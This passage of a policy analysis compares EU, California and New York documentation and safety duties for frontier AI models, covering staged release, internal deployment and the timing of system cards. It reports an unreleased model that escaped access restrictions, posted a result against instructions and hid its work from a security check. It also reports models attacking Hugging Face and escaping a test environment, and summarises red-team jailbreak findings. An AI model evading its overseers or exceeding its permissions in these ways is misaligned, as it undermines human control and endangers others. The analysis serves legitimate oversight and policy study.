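In practice a signatory can avoid most of these assessments. An update doesn't trigger the rule if the reasons for accepting the risks still hold, and the signatory can write its original justification broadly enough to cover the improvements it expects. The Code encourages this to some extent, since the signatory must describe in the Model Report how it plans to develop the model over the next six months, and must set a safety margin that allows for abilities that improve after the assessment.

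For example, a model scores 7% on a dangerous task, and the company shows that its safeguards would keep the risk acceptable up to a score of 12%. If each update adds one percentage point, the first five stay within the limit and the sixth reaches 13%. The company then needs only one new full assessment in 18 weeks, rather than six assessments. It still has to test every version, because otherwise it wouldn't know when the model had passed 12%. It also needs safeguards strong enough for a score of 12% from the first day, which costs more than preparing for 7%.

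A rule that requires assessment before release could delay some urgent repairs, but a company that only tightens a filter can still release the change immediately, because the change doesn't weaken its reasons for accepting the risks. Retraining the model to refuse more requests is a harder case, since it can also affect other behaviour.

Under the state laws, small gains can add up, as they can with the Code's reference models, so a company that updates its model often might never have to report the updates. If its framework requires a new report after a gain of 10 points but compares each version only with the previous one, ten updates of 3 points each would add up to 30 points without a new report. The public would be relying on a system card for a much weaker model. A good framework would compare each version with the last one the company reported on, but SB 53 doesn't require this.

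### Is staged release a safety measure or a way to postpone the duties?

The Code lists staged access among its examples of safety mitigations. A company can limit API access to vetted users, expand it gradually based on monitoring, and hold back the weights at first. Staged access is sensible because some problems appear only in real use, and a company can withdraw a model much more easily from a few known customers than from the general public. With a model like Mythos, it also gives defenders of important software a head start.

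On a more suspicious reading, staging lets a company choose when its duties begin. The company could leave the EU out of the first stage, which is lawful and means that Europeans get both the model and its documentation later. It could also describe its first customers as testers, but that is risky if they are doing ordinary work with the model, because the transparency report would then be late.

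For a company that does neither, staging brings the duties forward. If it gives 50 companies a preview in April and opens the model to the public in June, its documents are due in April instead of June. The Code also ties the gradual expansion of access to post-market monitoring, which begins when a model enters the market. Its drafters therefore seem to have assumed that the early stages of a release already count as entering the market. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that staged release is mainly a way to avoid paperwork, although the earlier deadline does give companies a reason to call a preview a test.

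A better argument is that a staged release can separate the reporting duty from the wider launch. The April report describes a model that 50 vetted companies can use. When anyone can use it in June, California requires no new report unless the company has also substantially modified the model. The old report could then be out of date on the intended uses and restrictions, and its risk summary might depend on vetting that no longer happens. If the company left the old summary online uncorrected, the attorney general might call it misleading, but that is a much weaker safeguard than a duty to publish a new one.

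The Code deals with this better, though not completely. If the company accepted the risks in April because it vetted every user, opening the model to the public removes one of its reasons, so it has to update its Model Report. It could argue that it had changed only who could use the model, and so could finish the update within a reasonable time instead of before release, as the rule normally requires. But it would still have to reassess the risks and find them acceptable before June, so only the write-up could be late.

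California could close most of its own gap by requiring developers to update the transparency report when they open a restricted model to the public. A company that had monitored its preview properly would have very little extra work to do, and readers would get a risk summary that matched the model they could use.

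## What duties apply while a model is used only inside the company?

Developers use their own models well before customers can. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025, updated 2026), a legal commentary, reports that OpenAI's staff had GPT-4 for six months before its release. Anthropic gave its staff several snapshots of Claude Opus 4.6 late in training, and more employees used the model over time. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do on their own, estimated in May 2026 that the best internal models were on average about two months ahead of the best public ones.

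The version that staff use can also be riskier than the one on sale. Kwon and Casper (2026) point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that companies often give researchers a "helpful-only" version that complies with any request. Companies may also let it read private code, change experimental code or start training runs, which a public chatbot can't do on the company's servers. But only employees can use it, and the company knows who they are.

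Giving a model to employees isn't deployment under the state laws, so it doesn't trigger a transparency report. California and New York have separate rules for internal use. How far the EU AI Act applies to such use is disputed.

### Frameworks and summaries in California and New York

A large developer's published framework must describe how the company manages catastrophic risk from using its own models internally, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a US think tank, connects this rule to growing concern about AI systems that evade their safety controls. The framework must also set out a review for decisions to launch a model or use it "extensively internally", so a developer may have to carry out the review months before launch.

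Neither state defines "extensively". Kwon and Casper note that it could refer to the length or volume of use, how closely the company connects the model to its other systems, or how much it relies on the results. A company that gives a new model to 30 engineers in the first week, 300 in the third and 3,000 in the sixth could plausibly hold the review at any of these points. The company's framework must explain how it decides that a model is "substantially modified", but need not explain how it decides that a model is used "extensively". A company that writes down a threshold, such as use by 10% of its staff, must follow it.

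Large developers must also regularly send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, whether or not that use is extensive. The table compares the rules in SB 53, as AGORA reproduces it, with those in the New York State Legislature's text.

| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
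| Schedule | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule that the developer sets and communicates in writing | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule that the office agrees to |
| Access within government | Staff with a specific need to know | Authorised staff, and other government bodies if the office decides to share |
| Public access | Exempt from the public records law | Exempt from the freedom of information law |

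A developer in California could report every six months if it tells the state and the schedule is reasonable, but in New York it would need the office's consent.

New York's office must consider sending the summaries to the attorney general, who can sue. California's sharing provision lists only incident reports and employee reports, so the Office of Emergency Services may have no clear power to pass the summaries on. Kwon and Casper describe that provision as covering reports in general, which seems too broad. New York's disclosure exemption refers to internal-use reports under Section 1421, but the duty to send them is in Section 1422. A court would probably treat this as a drafting slip.

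The summaries have limited value as evidence. The laws require a summary of "any assessment", so a company that assessed nothing in a quarter could argue it had nothing to send. The state doesn't receive the underlying test results and, as Kwon and Casper stress, has no mechanism to check what the company writes. California's yearly public report, which starts in January 2027, covers safety incidents but not these summaries.

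Smaller developers don't have to send summaries. A start-up with $3 billion from investors and little revenue could train a model above the threshold and use it only in-house, and state law wouldn't require it to produce a framework, summary or transparency report. It would still have to report critical safety incidents. Because an in-house model brings in no sales, the company could stay below the $500 million revenue line for years.

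### Does the AI Act cover internal use?

The Act applies to AI systems that a company places on the market or "puts into service", which includes the company's own use. For general-purpose models, it mentions only placing on the market. On a plain reading, a model that only employees use is therefore outside the Act. Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, partly supports this reading by excluding models used in purely internal processes if those processes aren't essential for providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights.

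According to the European Commission's FAQ, using a model in-house counts as placing it on the market if a product or service for outsiders depends on that use, or if the use affects people's rights in the Union. *EU AI Act unpacked*, a summary by the law firm Freshfields, lists such use alongside ordinary routes to market such as APIs and app stores. Under this test, a developer that uses an unreleased model to rank job applicants in Dublin has placed it on the market, but using the model only to summarise staff meetings would not count.

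Programming is much harder to classify. Kwon and Casper cite a statement by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI generated about 90% of the company's internal code. If an unreleased model writes most of the code for an app that customers pay for, its work could well be essential to that app. The developer could reply that its engineers would manage with the previous model.

Pistillo argues for wider coverage, in three steps:

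- Employees rarely use a bare model. The company connects it to tools, data and permissions, and so turns it into an AI system.
- By giving this system to its staff in the Union, the company puts it into service for its own use.
- Recital 97 also provides that a model counts as placed on the market once its provider has built it into its own system and put that system into service.

Kwon and Casper accept this reasoning and think it would cover most models that companies use for real work internally. Its weak point is that it depends on a recital, which can help a court interpret an article but can't override it. This recital also contains the exclusion for internal processes. The argument also requires some use in the Union, so a developer might avoid the Act by keeping a model away from its European offices. Pistillo calls the meaning of "in the Union" unclear and the whole question open.

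A developer might instead rely on the Act's exemption for models made and used solely for scientific research and development. Pistillo thinks the exemption wouldn't cover a model that helps to build the next commercial one, because the Act distinguishes scientific from product-oriented research. He borrows a test from the EU's chemicals regulation, under which scientific research happens in controlled conditions and involves less than a tonne of a substance a year, while product research includes scaling up production. By analogy, the exemption would cover a model that researchers train to misbehave so that they can study it, but not one that speeds up the training of a successor. The distinction is reasonable, but a court may not accept chemicals law as a guide to AI.

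If Pistillo is right, a signatory of the Code of Practice would have to give the AI Office a Model Report when its staff in the EU first used the system, perhaps two months before the public launch. Kwon and Casper instead write that for internal-only systems the AI Office mainly receives the company's general framework, because the Model Report is due only when a model enters the market. This is hard to reconcile with their view that internal use usually counts as entering the market.

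### Duties that run through the whole lifecycle

Some duties apply before launch to a model that the company intends to sell in the EU. The Commission expects providers of systemic-risk models to assess risks and protect the model against theft throughout its lifecycle, including before release.

The Code's rule on acceptable risks covers developing and using a model as well as selling it. A company that concludes in March that its new model is too dangerous for its own engineers to use must therefore add safeguards or stop, even if the launch is planned for June. It doesn't have to tell the AI Office at the time.

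The AI Office learns about most internal use afterwards. The Model Report must describe how the company has used the model so far, including to develop, supervise or evaluate other models, and how other AI models will help develop this one over the next six months. These details matter because the Code lists the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk. If the company never launches the model, and the AI Act doesn't treat internal use as a launch, there is no Model Report.

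Kwon and Casper point out that the Code's duty to report serious incidents covers a model's whole lifecycle, so a signatory must report a serious cybersecurity breach even if it never releases the model involved.

### How launch paperwork could increase risk

Kwon and Casper warn that if regulation focuses on external release, the most capable systems may stay inside companies, where oversight is weakest. Another concern is that if documentation requirements delay the launch but not internal use, staff will have access to a powerful model for longer before outside researchers, journalists and customers can examine it.

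In the earlier calendar, a company had its product ready to launch after 15 business days but needed 25 to finish its tests and Model Report. During those ten extra business days, employees would keep using the model with fewer safeguards than customers get, and nobody outside the company could report a problem. If the company's best internal model was 60 days ahead of its public one, the delay would add 14 calendar days and increase the lead to 74.

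Staff would use the model during those ten days even if it launched on day 15, so the paperwork adds no internal use. It does postpone outside scrutiny, but that scrutiny would be of limited help because outsiders test the public version, with its refusals and filters, and can't see what the model does with access to the company's own code. They may still find weaknesses that both versions share. The delay also keeps the model from criminals for two weeks. For a delay this short, the net effect on risk is probably small and could be positive or negative.

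The argument is stronger for a model that the company never launches. A developer might keep its best model for its own research and sell a weaker one. Launch duties add only a minor reason to do so, because a few weeks of testing and writing cost far less than the sales the best model would normally bring in. Secrecy and the advantage of faster research seem much more likely motives.

The state summaries are meant to give officials some view of this period, but a summary every three months can easily miss it. If a model spends 60 days inside the company and the launch falls at a random point in a 91-day reporting cycle, the chance that a summary falls due during those 60 days is about 66%. If the launch is delayed by two weeks, the chance rises to about 81%. The state would therefore first learn of internal use after launch for about one model in three, or one in five with the delay. Even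 a summary that arrives in time may leave out a model that the company hasn't yet assessed.

Under the Code, a signatory decides in advance when to run lighter tests during development, for example after a certain amount of additional training computation or when it gives the model new tools. The results can warn the company in time to act, but they normally reach the AI Office only with the Model Report. Kwon and Casper also worry that a company may connect a model to one more internal system each week, judge every step too minor to matter, and end up with something very different from what it tested.

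### OpenAI's long-horizon model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) is an unusually detailed account of trouble with an unreleased model. The company designed the model to work alone for very long periods. About two months before publication, it announced that the model had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. A limited group of staff used the model under monitoring.

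The model was much more persistent than its predecessors and kept looking for a way past technical barriers where they had given up. In one case it got around restrictions on outside access and posted a result publicly, although it had been told to share it only internally. In another it disguised part of its work so that an automated security check wouldn't stop it. OpenAI's existing pre-deployment tests had not revealed this behaviour.

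OpenAI paused internal access, turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to remember instructions better during long tasks, and added a monitor that follows a whole sequence of actions and can interrupt it. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged the missed ones to be low-severity. It then restored limited access, several weeks before publishing the account.

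At the time, California's law was in force and New York's was not. The EU's duties applied, but the Commission couldn't yet enforce them. Assuming that the model was above California's threshold, OpenAI owed the state the following:

- **Transparency report:** none, because no third party could use the model. Posting a model's result in public doesn't make the model available.
- **Review before extensive internal use:** probably none yet, since OpenAI describes the use as limited.
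- **Internal-use summary:** due within three months by default. If OpenAI assessed the risk in late May, the state should have had a summary by late August, unless the company had set a different schedule.
- **Incident report:** due within 15 days of discovery, but only if the behaviour was a critical safety incident.

It is hard to say whether OpenAI had to file an incident report. Nobody died or was injured, so the behaviour would be reportable only if the model used deceptive techniques to defeat OpenAI's controls and this showed a materially greater catastrophic risk. The model disguised its work from a security check, which looks deceptive, but it openly told its user what it was doing. OpenAI could also argue that posting a research result endangered no one. The exception for tests designed to provoke deception probably doesn't help the company, since OpenAI describes the first case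 as a test of research ability. OpenAI doesn't mention a report in its account, and any report would be confidential. If the same thing happened in New York in 2027 and met the definition, the company would have 72 hours to report it.

In the EU, a model's escape from its restrictions might count as a serious cybersecurity breach, which signatories to the Code must report within five days. That depends on the harm, and on whether the Code's duties had begun for a model that OpenAI had not yet put on the market.

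This case gives little support to the idea that launch paperwork keeps dangerous models inside companies. OpenAI attributes the pause to the model's behaviour and mentions no documents that held up a release. Internal use also made the model safer, because monitored use by a few employees exposed problems that the tests had missed. If OpenAI had launched the model as soon as it passed those tests, customers would have discovered the problems in their own systems. The case does support Kwon and Casper's complaint about visibility, since the public found out only because OpenAI chose to disclose the problems after fixing them.

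OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in the summer. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, which OpenAI published afterward, acknowledged that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow with the models' abilities. In California, an intrusion that injures nobody and causes less than $1 billion in damage is a critical safety incident only if it meets the same test of deception and greater risk. The EU's rules led to more reporting, since both OpenAI and Anthropic filed the incident reports that Virkkunen mentioned.

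### Moving the trigger to first internal use

Kwon and Casper argue that internal use of a model should trigger the same safety and security requirements as the sale of a comparable one. They set out several ways to define when the duties begin, but don't recommend one particular reform.

Duties might begin when a company relies on a model for important work, gives it access to sensitive infrastructure, or runs it with reduced safeguards. This trigger matches the risk well, but regulators would have to rely on the company to report when this happens. Duties could instead begin when tests show certain capabilities, such as advanced ability in biology or sophisticated deception. Kwon and Casper note that companies might then train models to do well on the tests.

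A limit on computing power would be easier to check. For example, a rule could let a company use 10^24 operations to run a model internally before it had to file anything. If the model needs 5 × 10^12 operations per token (a word or part of a word), that allows 200 billion tokens. A company with 2,000 employees each using 10 million tokens a day would reach the limit in ten days. But the limit would measure the scale of use much better than the danger, because one employee could ask a few dozen questions about a dangerous virus and use almost none of the allowance.

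In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would require developers of advanced models to give the Department of Energy their code, training data and models on request, even if they hadn't released anything. But the bill would prohibit only non-compliant releases outside the company, so Kwon and Casper conclude that it couldn't be enforced against a model that stays inside. The department would also have to know that a model existed before it could request it.

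*Trust but Verify*, a November 2026 report for the Carnegie Endowment by Ziosi, Scott Singer and others, urges California to make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. It also urges the state to prepare for AI that fully automates AI research, which would happen almost entirely inside companies. Its summary doesn't call for a new trigger.

Requiring the full set of launch documents before any internal use would make staff wait five weeks to use a new model, since the tests and the Model Report took 25 business days in the earlier calendar. During that time the company couldn't run the kind of limited trial that exposed the faults in OpenAI's model. It would probably call the trial "testing" to avoid the wait, and lawyers would then argue about whether a trial by 30 engineers counts as testing or use.

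A short notice would avoid most of this. The developer could notify the regulator within a week of employees starting to use a new model, stating what access the model has and which risk assessments are finished. The detailed documents could wait until launch. New York's office may be able to require something like this under its power to consider further reporting rules. The office would then know which models to ask about, information that its register of companies doesn't include.

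## Have developers produced the documents on time?

In 2025, Google and xAI published safety documents for their flagship models weeks after launch, and OpenAI released a model without one. No law set a deadline at the time. Since California set a deadline in January 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic have each published a system card on the day of a major launch. In the first public dispute under the law, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaching a different duty, to follow its own framework, in a launch whose documents were on time.

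### Late and missing documents in 2025

These three cases are history, since all the launches took place before the EU's model duties began.

| Model | Launch | Safety document | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | Model card, mid-April 2025 | About three weeks |
| OpenAI GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | No system card | None to measure |
| xAI Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | Model card, 20 August 2025 | 42 days |

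Google said that the March version was experimental and that documentation would follow when the model became generally available. The card it published in April was short, and critics said it gave too little detail on dangerous capabilities. That August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking a promise on safety reporting it made at a 2024 AI summit in Seoul. OpenAI said GPT-4.1 needed no system card because it wasn't a frontier model. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticised xAI for launching Grok 4 without a safety report.

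Under SB 53, Google's explanation would fail, because a preview counts as a deployment once customers can use it for their own work. OpenAI's would succeed only if GPT-4.1 had been trained with no more than 10^26 operations. OpenAI hasn't published that figure, so even today an outsider who noticed a missing card couldn't be sure the company owed one.

### Launches since January 2026

The table covers three launches since SB 53 took effect. The gap is the number of days between first outside access and the document.

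| Model | First outside access | Document | Published | Length | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-5.3-Codex | 5 February 2026 | System card | 5 February 2026 | About 10,000 words | 0 days |
| Anthropic Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April 2026 | System card | 7 April 2026 | Not confirmed | 0 days |
| OpenAI GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | Not confirmed | Not confirmed | Not confirmed | Not confirmed |

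The table has no rows for Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral and the Chinese developers because the dates of their 2026 launches and documents remain unconfirmed. It therefore can't show whether Google and xAI, whose 2025 documents were late, have improved. Mistral and some Chinese developers may be below California's threshold, in which case they don't have to publish a transparency report there.

Two system cards published on time are weak evidence about the industry. Even if half of all launches had late documents, two launches picked at random would both be on time a quarter of the time. These two also weren't picked at random, since they come from companies that were publishing system cards long before the law. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that the stricter state bills failed while more modest ones that mirror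 industry practice became law. It is therefore hard to credit SB 53 for the timing, since these companies would probably have published on launch day anyway. A company that used to publish late would be a better test of the law's effect.

A gap of zero days also doesn't prove that a card was on time, because a date on a web page doesn't include the hour. A card published six hours after the model could still appear on time in the table.

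A document's timing is also separate from its content. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) covers the main subjects that SB 53 requires of a large developer, including the role of outside evaluators. Two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute, had early access to the model. The UK testers spent about ten hours attacking the filter that blocks dangerous hacking requests. They found a single-message trick that got forbidden answers to about 78% of the test questions when allowed up to 200 attempts per question.

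OpenAI also reported a campaign in which expert testers spent 1,375 hours looking for "universal jailbreaks", tricks that work on many forbidden requests. They found six complete ones and 14 partial ones. In a second campaign of 2,151 hours, testers found 132 cases in which the filter failed to block something it should have. The testers used earlier models, from GPT-5.2-Thinking in December 2025 to GPT-5.2-Codex in January 2026, and OpenAI wrote that a newer model could change some results, though probably not by much.

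OpenAI launched the model anyway. It argued that such tricks are hard to find, that its monitoring would still catch people who used them, and that it could fix the gaps after launch. SB 53 allows this because it sets no safety standard that a model must meet before launch. Readers of the card learn of serious weaknesses on launch day, which is more than readers of the late 2025 documents got, but they have to judge the company's reasoning for themselves.

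### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework rates a model "High" for cybersecurity if the model removes existing obstacles to large-scale hacking, for example by running a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target without help.

OpenAI uses three tests as warning signs: solving hacking puzzles written for professionals, consistently finding and exploiting known weaknesses in web applications, and attacking a simulated network from start to finish. GPT-5.2-Codex had fallen short on consistency. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three thresholds, though it only matched its predecessor on the puzzles and scored 90% against 87% on the web applications. According to OpenAI, passing all three is necessary for a High rating but doesn't prove that a model has reached that level. The company had no definitive evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had reached it, but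 treated the model as High because it couldn't rule that out. On launch day, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had written on X that the model "hits 'high'", without mentioning this uncertainty.

Under the framework, a High rating requires OpenAI to tighten its security, guard against misuse by customers, and help defenders prepare for similar attacks. OpenAI must also guard against misalignment when staff use the model heavily inside the company, in case the model deceives them, hides its abilities or sabotages research. The dispute concerned this last safeguard.

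Five days after the launch, Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, was accusing OpenAI of skipping the misalignment safeguards. The group argued that OpenAI had broken the law as well as a promise, because SB 53 makes a published framework binding.

OpenAI had anticipated the objection in a note near the end of the system card. It wrote that it had "recently realized" that the framework's wording was ambiguous and could suggest that any model rated High for cybersecurity needs these safeguards inside the company. It said it had meant that they are needed when high cyber ability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It saw no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had such autonomy, so by its account the condition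 wasn't met. A spokesperson told Nolan that the company was confident it complied with SB 53, and that its internal Safety Advisory Group had confirmed the judgment on autonomy.

If a High cyber rating is enough by itself, OpenAI very probably broke its framework. It monitored all staff use of Codex through the standard tools, but the checks came after the model had acted, and OpenAI admitted that they couldn't prevent harm in the way that a formal report on internal safeguards would require. If the rating counts only together with autonomy, OpenAI complied, provided that it assessed the model's autonomy correctly.

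OpenAI was much less sure about autonomy than its conclusion suggests. It wrote in the card that it had no robust test for autonomy and relied on substitutes, such as a benchmark of command-line tasks. The Midas Project replied that OpenAI therefore couldn't prove that the model lacked autonomy, and pointed out that the company's previous, weaker model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks independently. The card also reports that American government testers saw the model keep making progress on difficult hacking tasks after tens of hours of analysis. Human experts were using the model for part of that work, so this doesn't prove independence, but it gives some reason to doubt OpenAI's conclusion.

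OpenAI was also less cautious about autonomy than about hacking. It couldn't rule out that the model was dangerous at hacking, so it applied the safeguards against misuse. It had no reliable test to rule out long-range autonomy either, but it took the lack of evidence as a reason to do without the extra safeguards. If it had been equally cautious about both, it would have added them or limited how its staff used the model.

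Nathan Calvin, general counsel at the advocacy group Encode, rejected the claim of ambiguity after reading the documents. He complained that OpenAI had neither admitted departing from its plan nor updated it before the release. An update would have been easy, because SB 53's 30-day rule allowed OpenAI to change the framework on launch day and publish the new version as late as 7 March. OpenAI instead explained its intended meaning in the system card and promised to make it clearer in future versions of the framework. *Silent Revision* (2026) studies a related problem, undisclosed changes to developers' safety frameworks. OpenAI did disclose its interpretation, but not in the framework itself.

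On the available evidence, the Midas Project's case seems somewhat stronger, because OpenAI is bound by its published framework and concedes that the wording can be read against it. OpenAI's best defence is that ambiguous rules normally leave room for a reasonable interpretation, and that it stated its own openly on launch day. This defence would help more against a charge of misleading the public, where SB 53 has a good-faith exemption, than against a charge of not following the framework.

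The card was online on launch day, and nobody claimed that the report was late. Without the card's note on the wording, the Midas Project would have had much less evidence. Lateness is far easier to prove than a breach of the framework, because a prosecutor needs only two dates. To show that OpenAI broke its framework, the state would need to settle what the text means, find out which safeguards were running inside the company in February, and probably test the model's autonomy. Fortune mentioned possible fines running into millions of dollars, but at $1 million per violation, the total could reach that level only if the state counted several violations.

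Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called the episode especially embarrassing because SB 53 requires little more than honesty about a plan the company chose itself.

### What the state has done since

The attorney general's office told Nolan in February that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws, including its AI transparency laws, but that it couldn't confirm or deny an investigation. It has not publicly announced a finding on the Midas Project's claim. Its later steps concerned the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models.

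That attack reopened the February argument. The models reportedly worked on their own for days, which would seem to meet the autonomy condition. Nolan (2026) reports in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* that Johnston asked where the safeguards were now. Other experts thought the models had reached "Critical", the level above High, at which the framework commits OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. The wording again left room for dispute, because the Critical level refers to finding unknown flaws "of all severity levels", and Johnston acknowledged that the flaws used against Hugging Face might not have been severe enough. OpenAI didn't tell Nolan whether the models met the standard, and said it would publish a technical report after its review.

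Nolan describes the framework as a voluntary commitment in her July article but treats it as legally binding in her February article. Both descriptions are partly right, because OpenAI chooses what goes into the framework and California can penalise the company for ignoring it.

In August, California Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack. He served OpenAI with a subpoena on 29 September, and his office is also monitoring the AI industry's compliance with California laws, according to the office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). OpenAI told CBS News that it looked forward to providing information (*California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*).

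California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. The caption of his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws but not SB 53. The state alleges that OpenAI deliberately removed safeguards from experimental models, missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped their test environment, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it. Bonta's office also says that OpenAI hasn't answered its detailed questions about other incidents, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI* (2026).

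The older laws probably suited the state better than SB 53, whose fines would hardly affect a company of OpenAI's size. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the ones he calls risky. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit singles the company out over a problem every major AI lab has identified, and listed the technical reports and stronger safeguards it had produced since July.

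In February, OpenAI admitted that it checked its internally used models only after they had acted, and the state now alleges that the company noticed an escape too late. The lawsuit involves different models and a different test environment, so it doesn't prove the Midas Project right about GPT-5.3-Codex, but it does make the missing safeguard look more significant.

In a November report on SB 53, Ziosi and others at the Carnegie Endowment describe the law's approach as "trust but verify", in which companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, and government bodies check their claims. In the GPT-5.3-Codex case, the first public check came from a small watchdog group that read a system card. According to the report, California still has to decide how detailed frameworks should be, among other choices. A more detailed framework might have settled in advance whether autonomy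 was part of the condition.

### How researchers score the documents

Several studies have graded developers' documents since the laws began to take shape. They measure what companies disclose but provide little information about when they disclose it, so they can't replace a table of dates.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators covering how they build, test and distribute their main models. The average score fell from 58 the year before to 40. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney each scored 14. The index also compared companies that had signed the EU's Code of Practice with those that hadn't. Its researchers believed that the Code had so far had "minimal impact", since it came out halfway through their work and the Commission couldn't yet fine anyone. Signing doesn't guarantee openness, as the full signatories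 include both IBM and Mistral, the only EU-based company in the index, which scored lowest among them.

The researchers saw two ways EU rules could still make companies more open. Some signatories may publish their documentation, as the Code recommends, to please the AI Office, and the training-content summary is compulsory even for companies that haven't signed. An index compiled after the Commission gained its enforcement powers would be a much better test of both.

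*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best practices from all twelve would have scored only 52%. Almost none of the frameworks set a numerical limit on the risk the company would accept or specified when it would stop developing a model.

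These scores are poor, but they don't show that anyone broke the law. SB 53 doesn't prescribe how strict a framework must be, so one that scores 8% might comply. The study suggests that regulators could use such assessments to find gaps that need new rules, which seems a better use than prosecution. The scores could mislead a prosecutor, because a detailed framework earns more points but also contains more promises that the company can break.

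*AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) used a cheaper method, a pipeline in which several language models collect a developer's public documentation and score its completeness by consensus. Grading 50 models cost less than $3. The best developers, including xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic, scored around 80%, and most others scored below 60%. The pipeline uses only public documents, on the grounds that regulators, auditors and users have to work with the same material.

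xAI came joint last in one study and close to the top in another, both published in December 2025, mostly because the researchers counted different things. The Transparency Index gives a lot of weight to training data, computing power and the effects of a model after release, and xAI discloses very little about these. The Atlas gives almost half of its weight to safety evaluations and critical risks. It is also based on Annex IV of the AI Act, which sets the documentation for high-risk AI systems such as hiring software, whereas general-purpose models fall under Annex XI. An 80% score in the Atlas therefore doesn't mean that a company has met 80% of its duties as a model provider. To check compliance with SB 53, researchers would need a different checklist, with the seven basic items and the risk summaries, and would need to record the date each appeared.

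Some early evidence comes from a separate California law, AB 2013, which has required developers of generative AI since January 2026 to publish a summary of their training data. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all posted documents, though they vary in detail. The paper concludes that some developers may rationally choose not to comply, because it isn't clear which US body would enforce such a duty and the penalty under the state's unfair-competition law is at most $2,500 per violation. A developer that reveals too much about its data might lose a copyright or privacy case worth far more.

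This reasoning applies less to SB 53, because the maximum penalty is 400 times higher and a risk summary is less likely to help somebody sue over training data. A company that found something alarming in its tests would still have a similar reason to keep the summary short.

### Reports that outsiders can't check

In the EU, signatories send the Model Report to the AI Office in confidence, and the Code doesn't require anyone to announce that it has arrived. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a company filed on launch day or a month late. Interim reports make lateness even harder to judge, since a full report that arrives 15 business days after launch may still be on time. The Midas Project would never have seen a Model Report, so the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute could hardly have started from one.

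The training-content summary is the only one of these documents that anyone can look for. The copyright letters that the Commission sent in August, partly over missing summaries, are the best official sign that some providers missed an EU documentation duty. They are not evidence of how many Model Reports were late.

The AI Office could fix part of this problem by publishing the date each systemic-risk model entered the EU market and the date its Model Report arrived. The Commission already has to publish a list of these models, so adding the two dates would take very little work. The dates would reveal no trade secrets or other sensitive information, since each model's existence would already be public.

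## Have these duties delayed launches?

So far there is no clear public evidence that a documentation duty has delayed a launch. Such evidence could be a developer naming a duty as the cause, longer pre-release intervals after the EU's duties began in August 2025 or California's in January 2026, or a model reaching Europe later than the United States because of the AI Act. The data are thin, though, and a delay of a week or two could easily go unnoticed.

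### Intervals before and after the laws

Developers seldom disclose when a main training run ended. OpenAI did for GPT-4, but none of the later models in the table below has a public end date. The closest substitute is the date outside testers first got a version of the model. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, collects these dates from system cards and testers' reports. Claude Opus 4.6 did the research for the list and miclchen checked only some of the entries, so a few may be wrong.

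| Model | Launch | Earliest dated step | Time before launch | Laws in force at launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-4 | March 2023 | Main training ended, August 2022 | About 7 months | None |
| OpenAI GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | Outside testing began, early March | About 2.5 months | None |
| OpenAI o1-mini | 12 September 2024 | METR got access, 28 August | 15 days | None |
| OpenAI o1-preview | 12 September 2024 | METR got access, 3 September | 9 days | None |
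| OpenAI GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | METR got access, 10 July | 28 days | EU |
| Anthropic Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute got access, 22 September | 7 days | EU |
| OpenAI GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR got access, 4 November | At least 10 days | EU |
| Anthropic Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute began testing, 13 November | 11 days | EU |
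| Anthropic Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | Apollo Research got access, 24 January | 12 days | EU and California |
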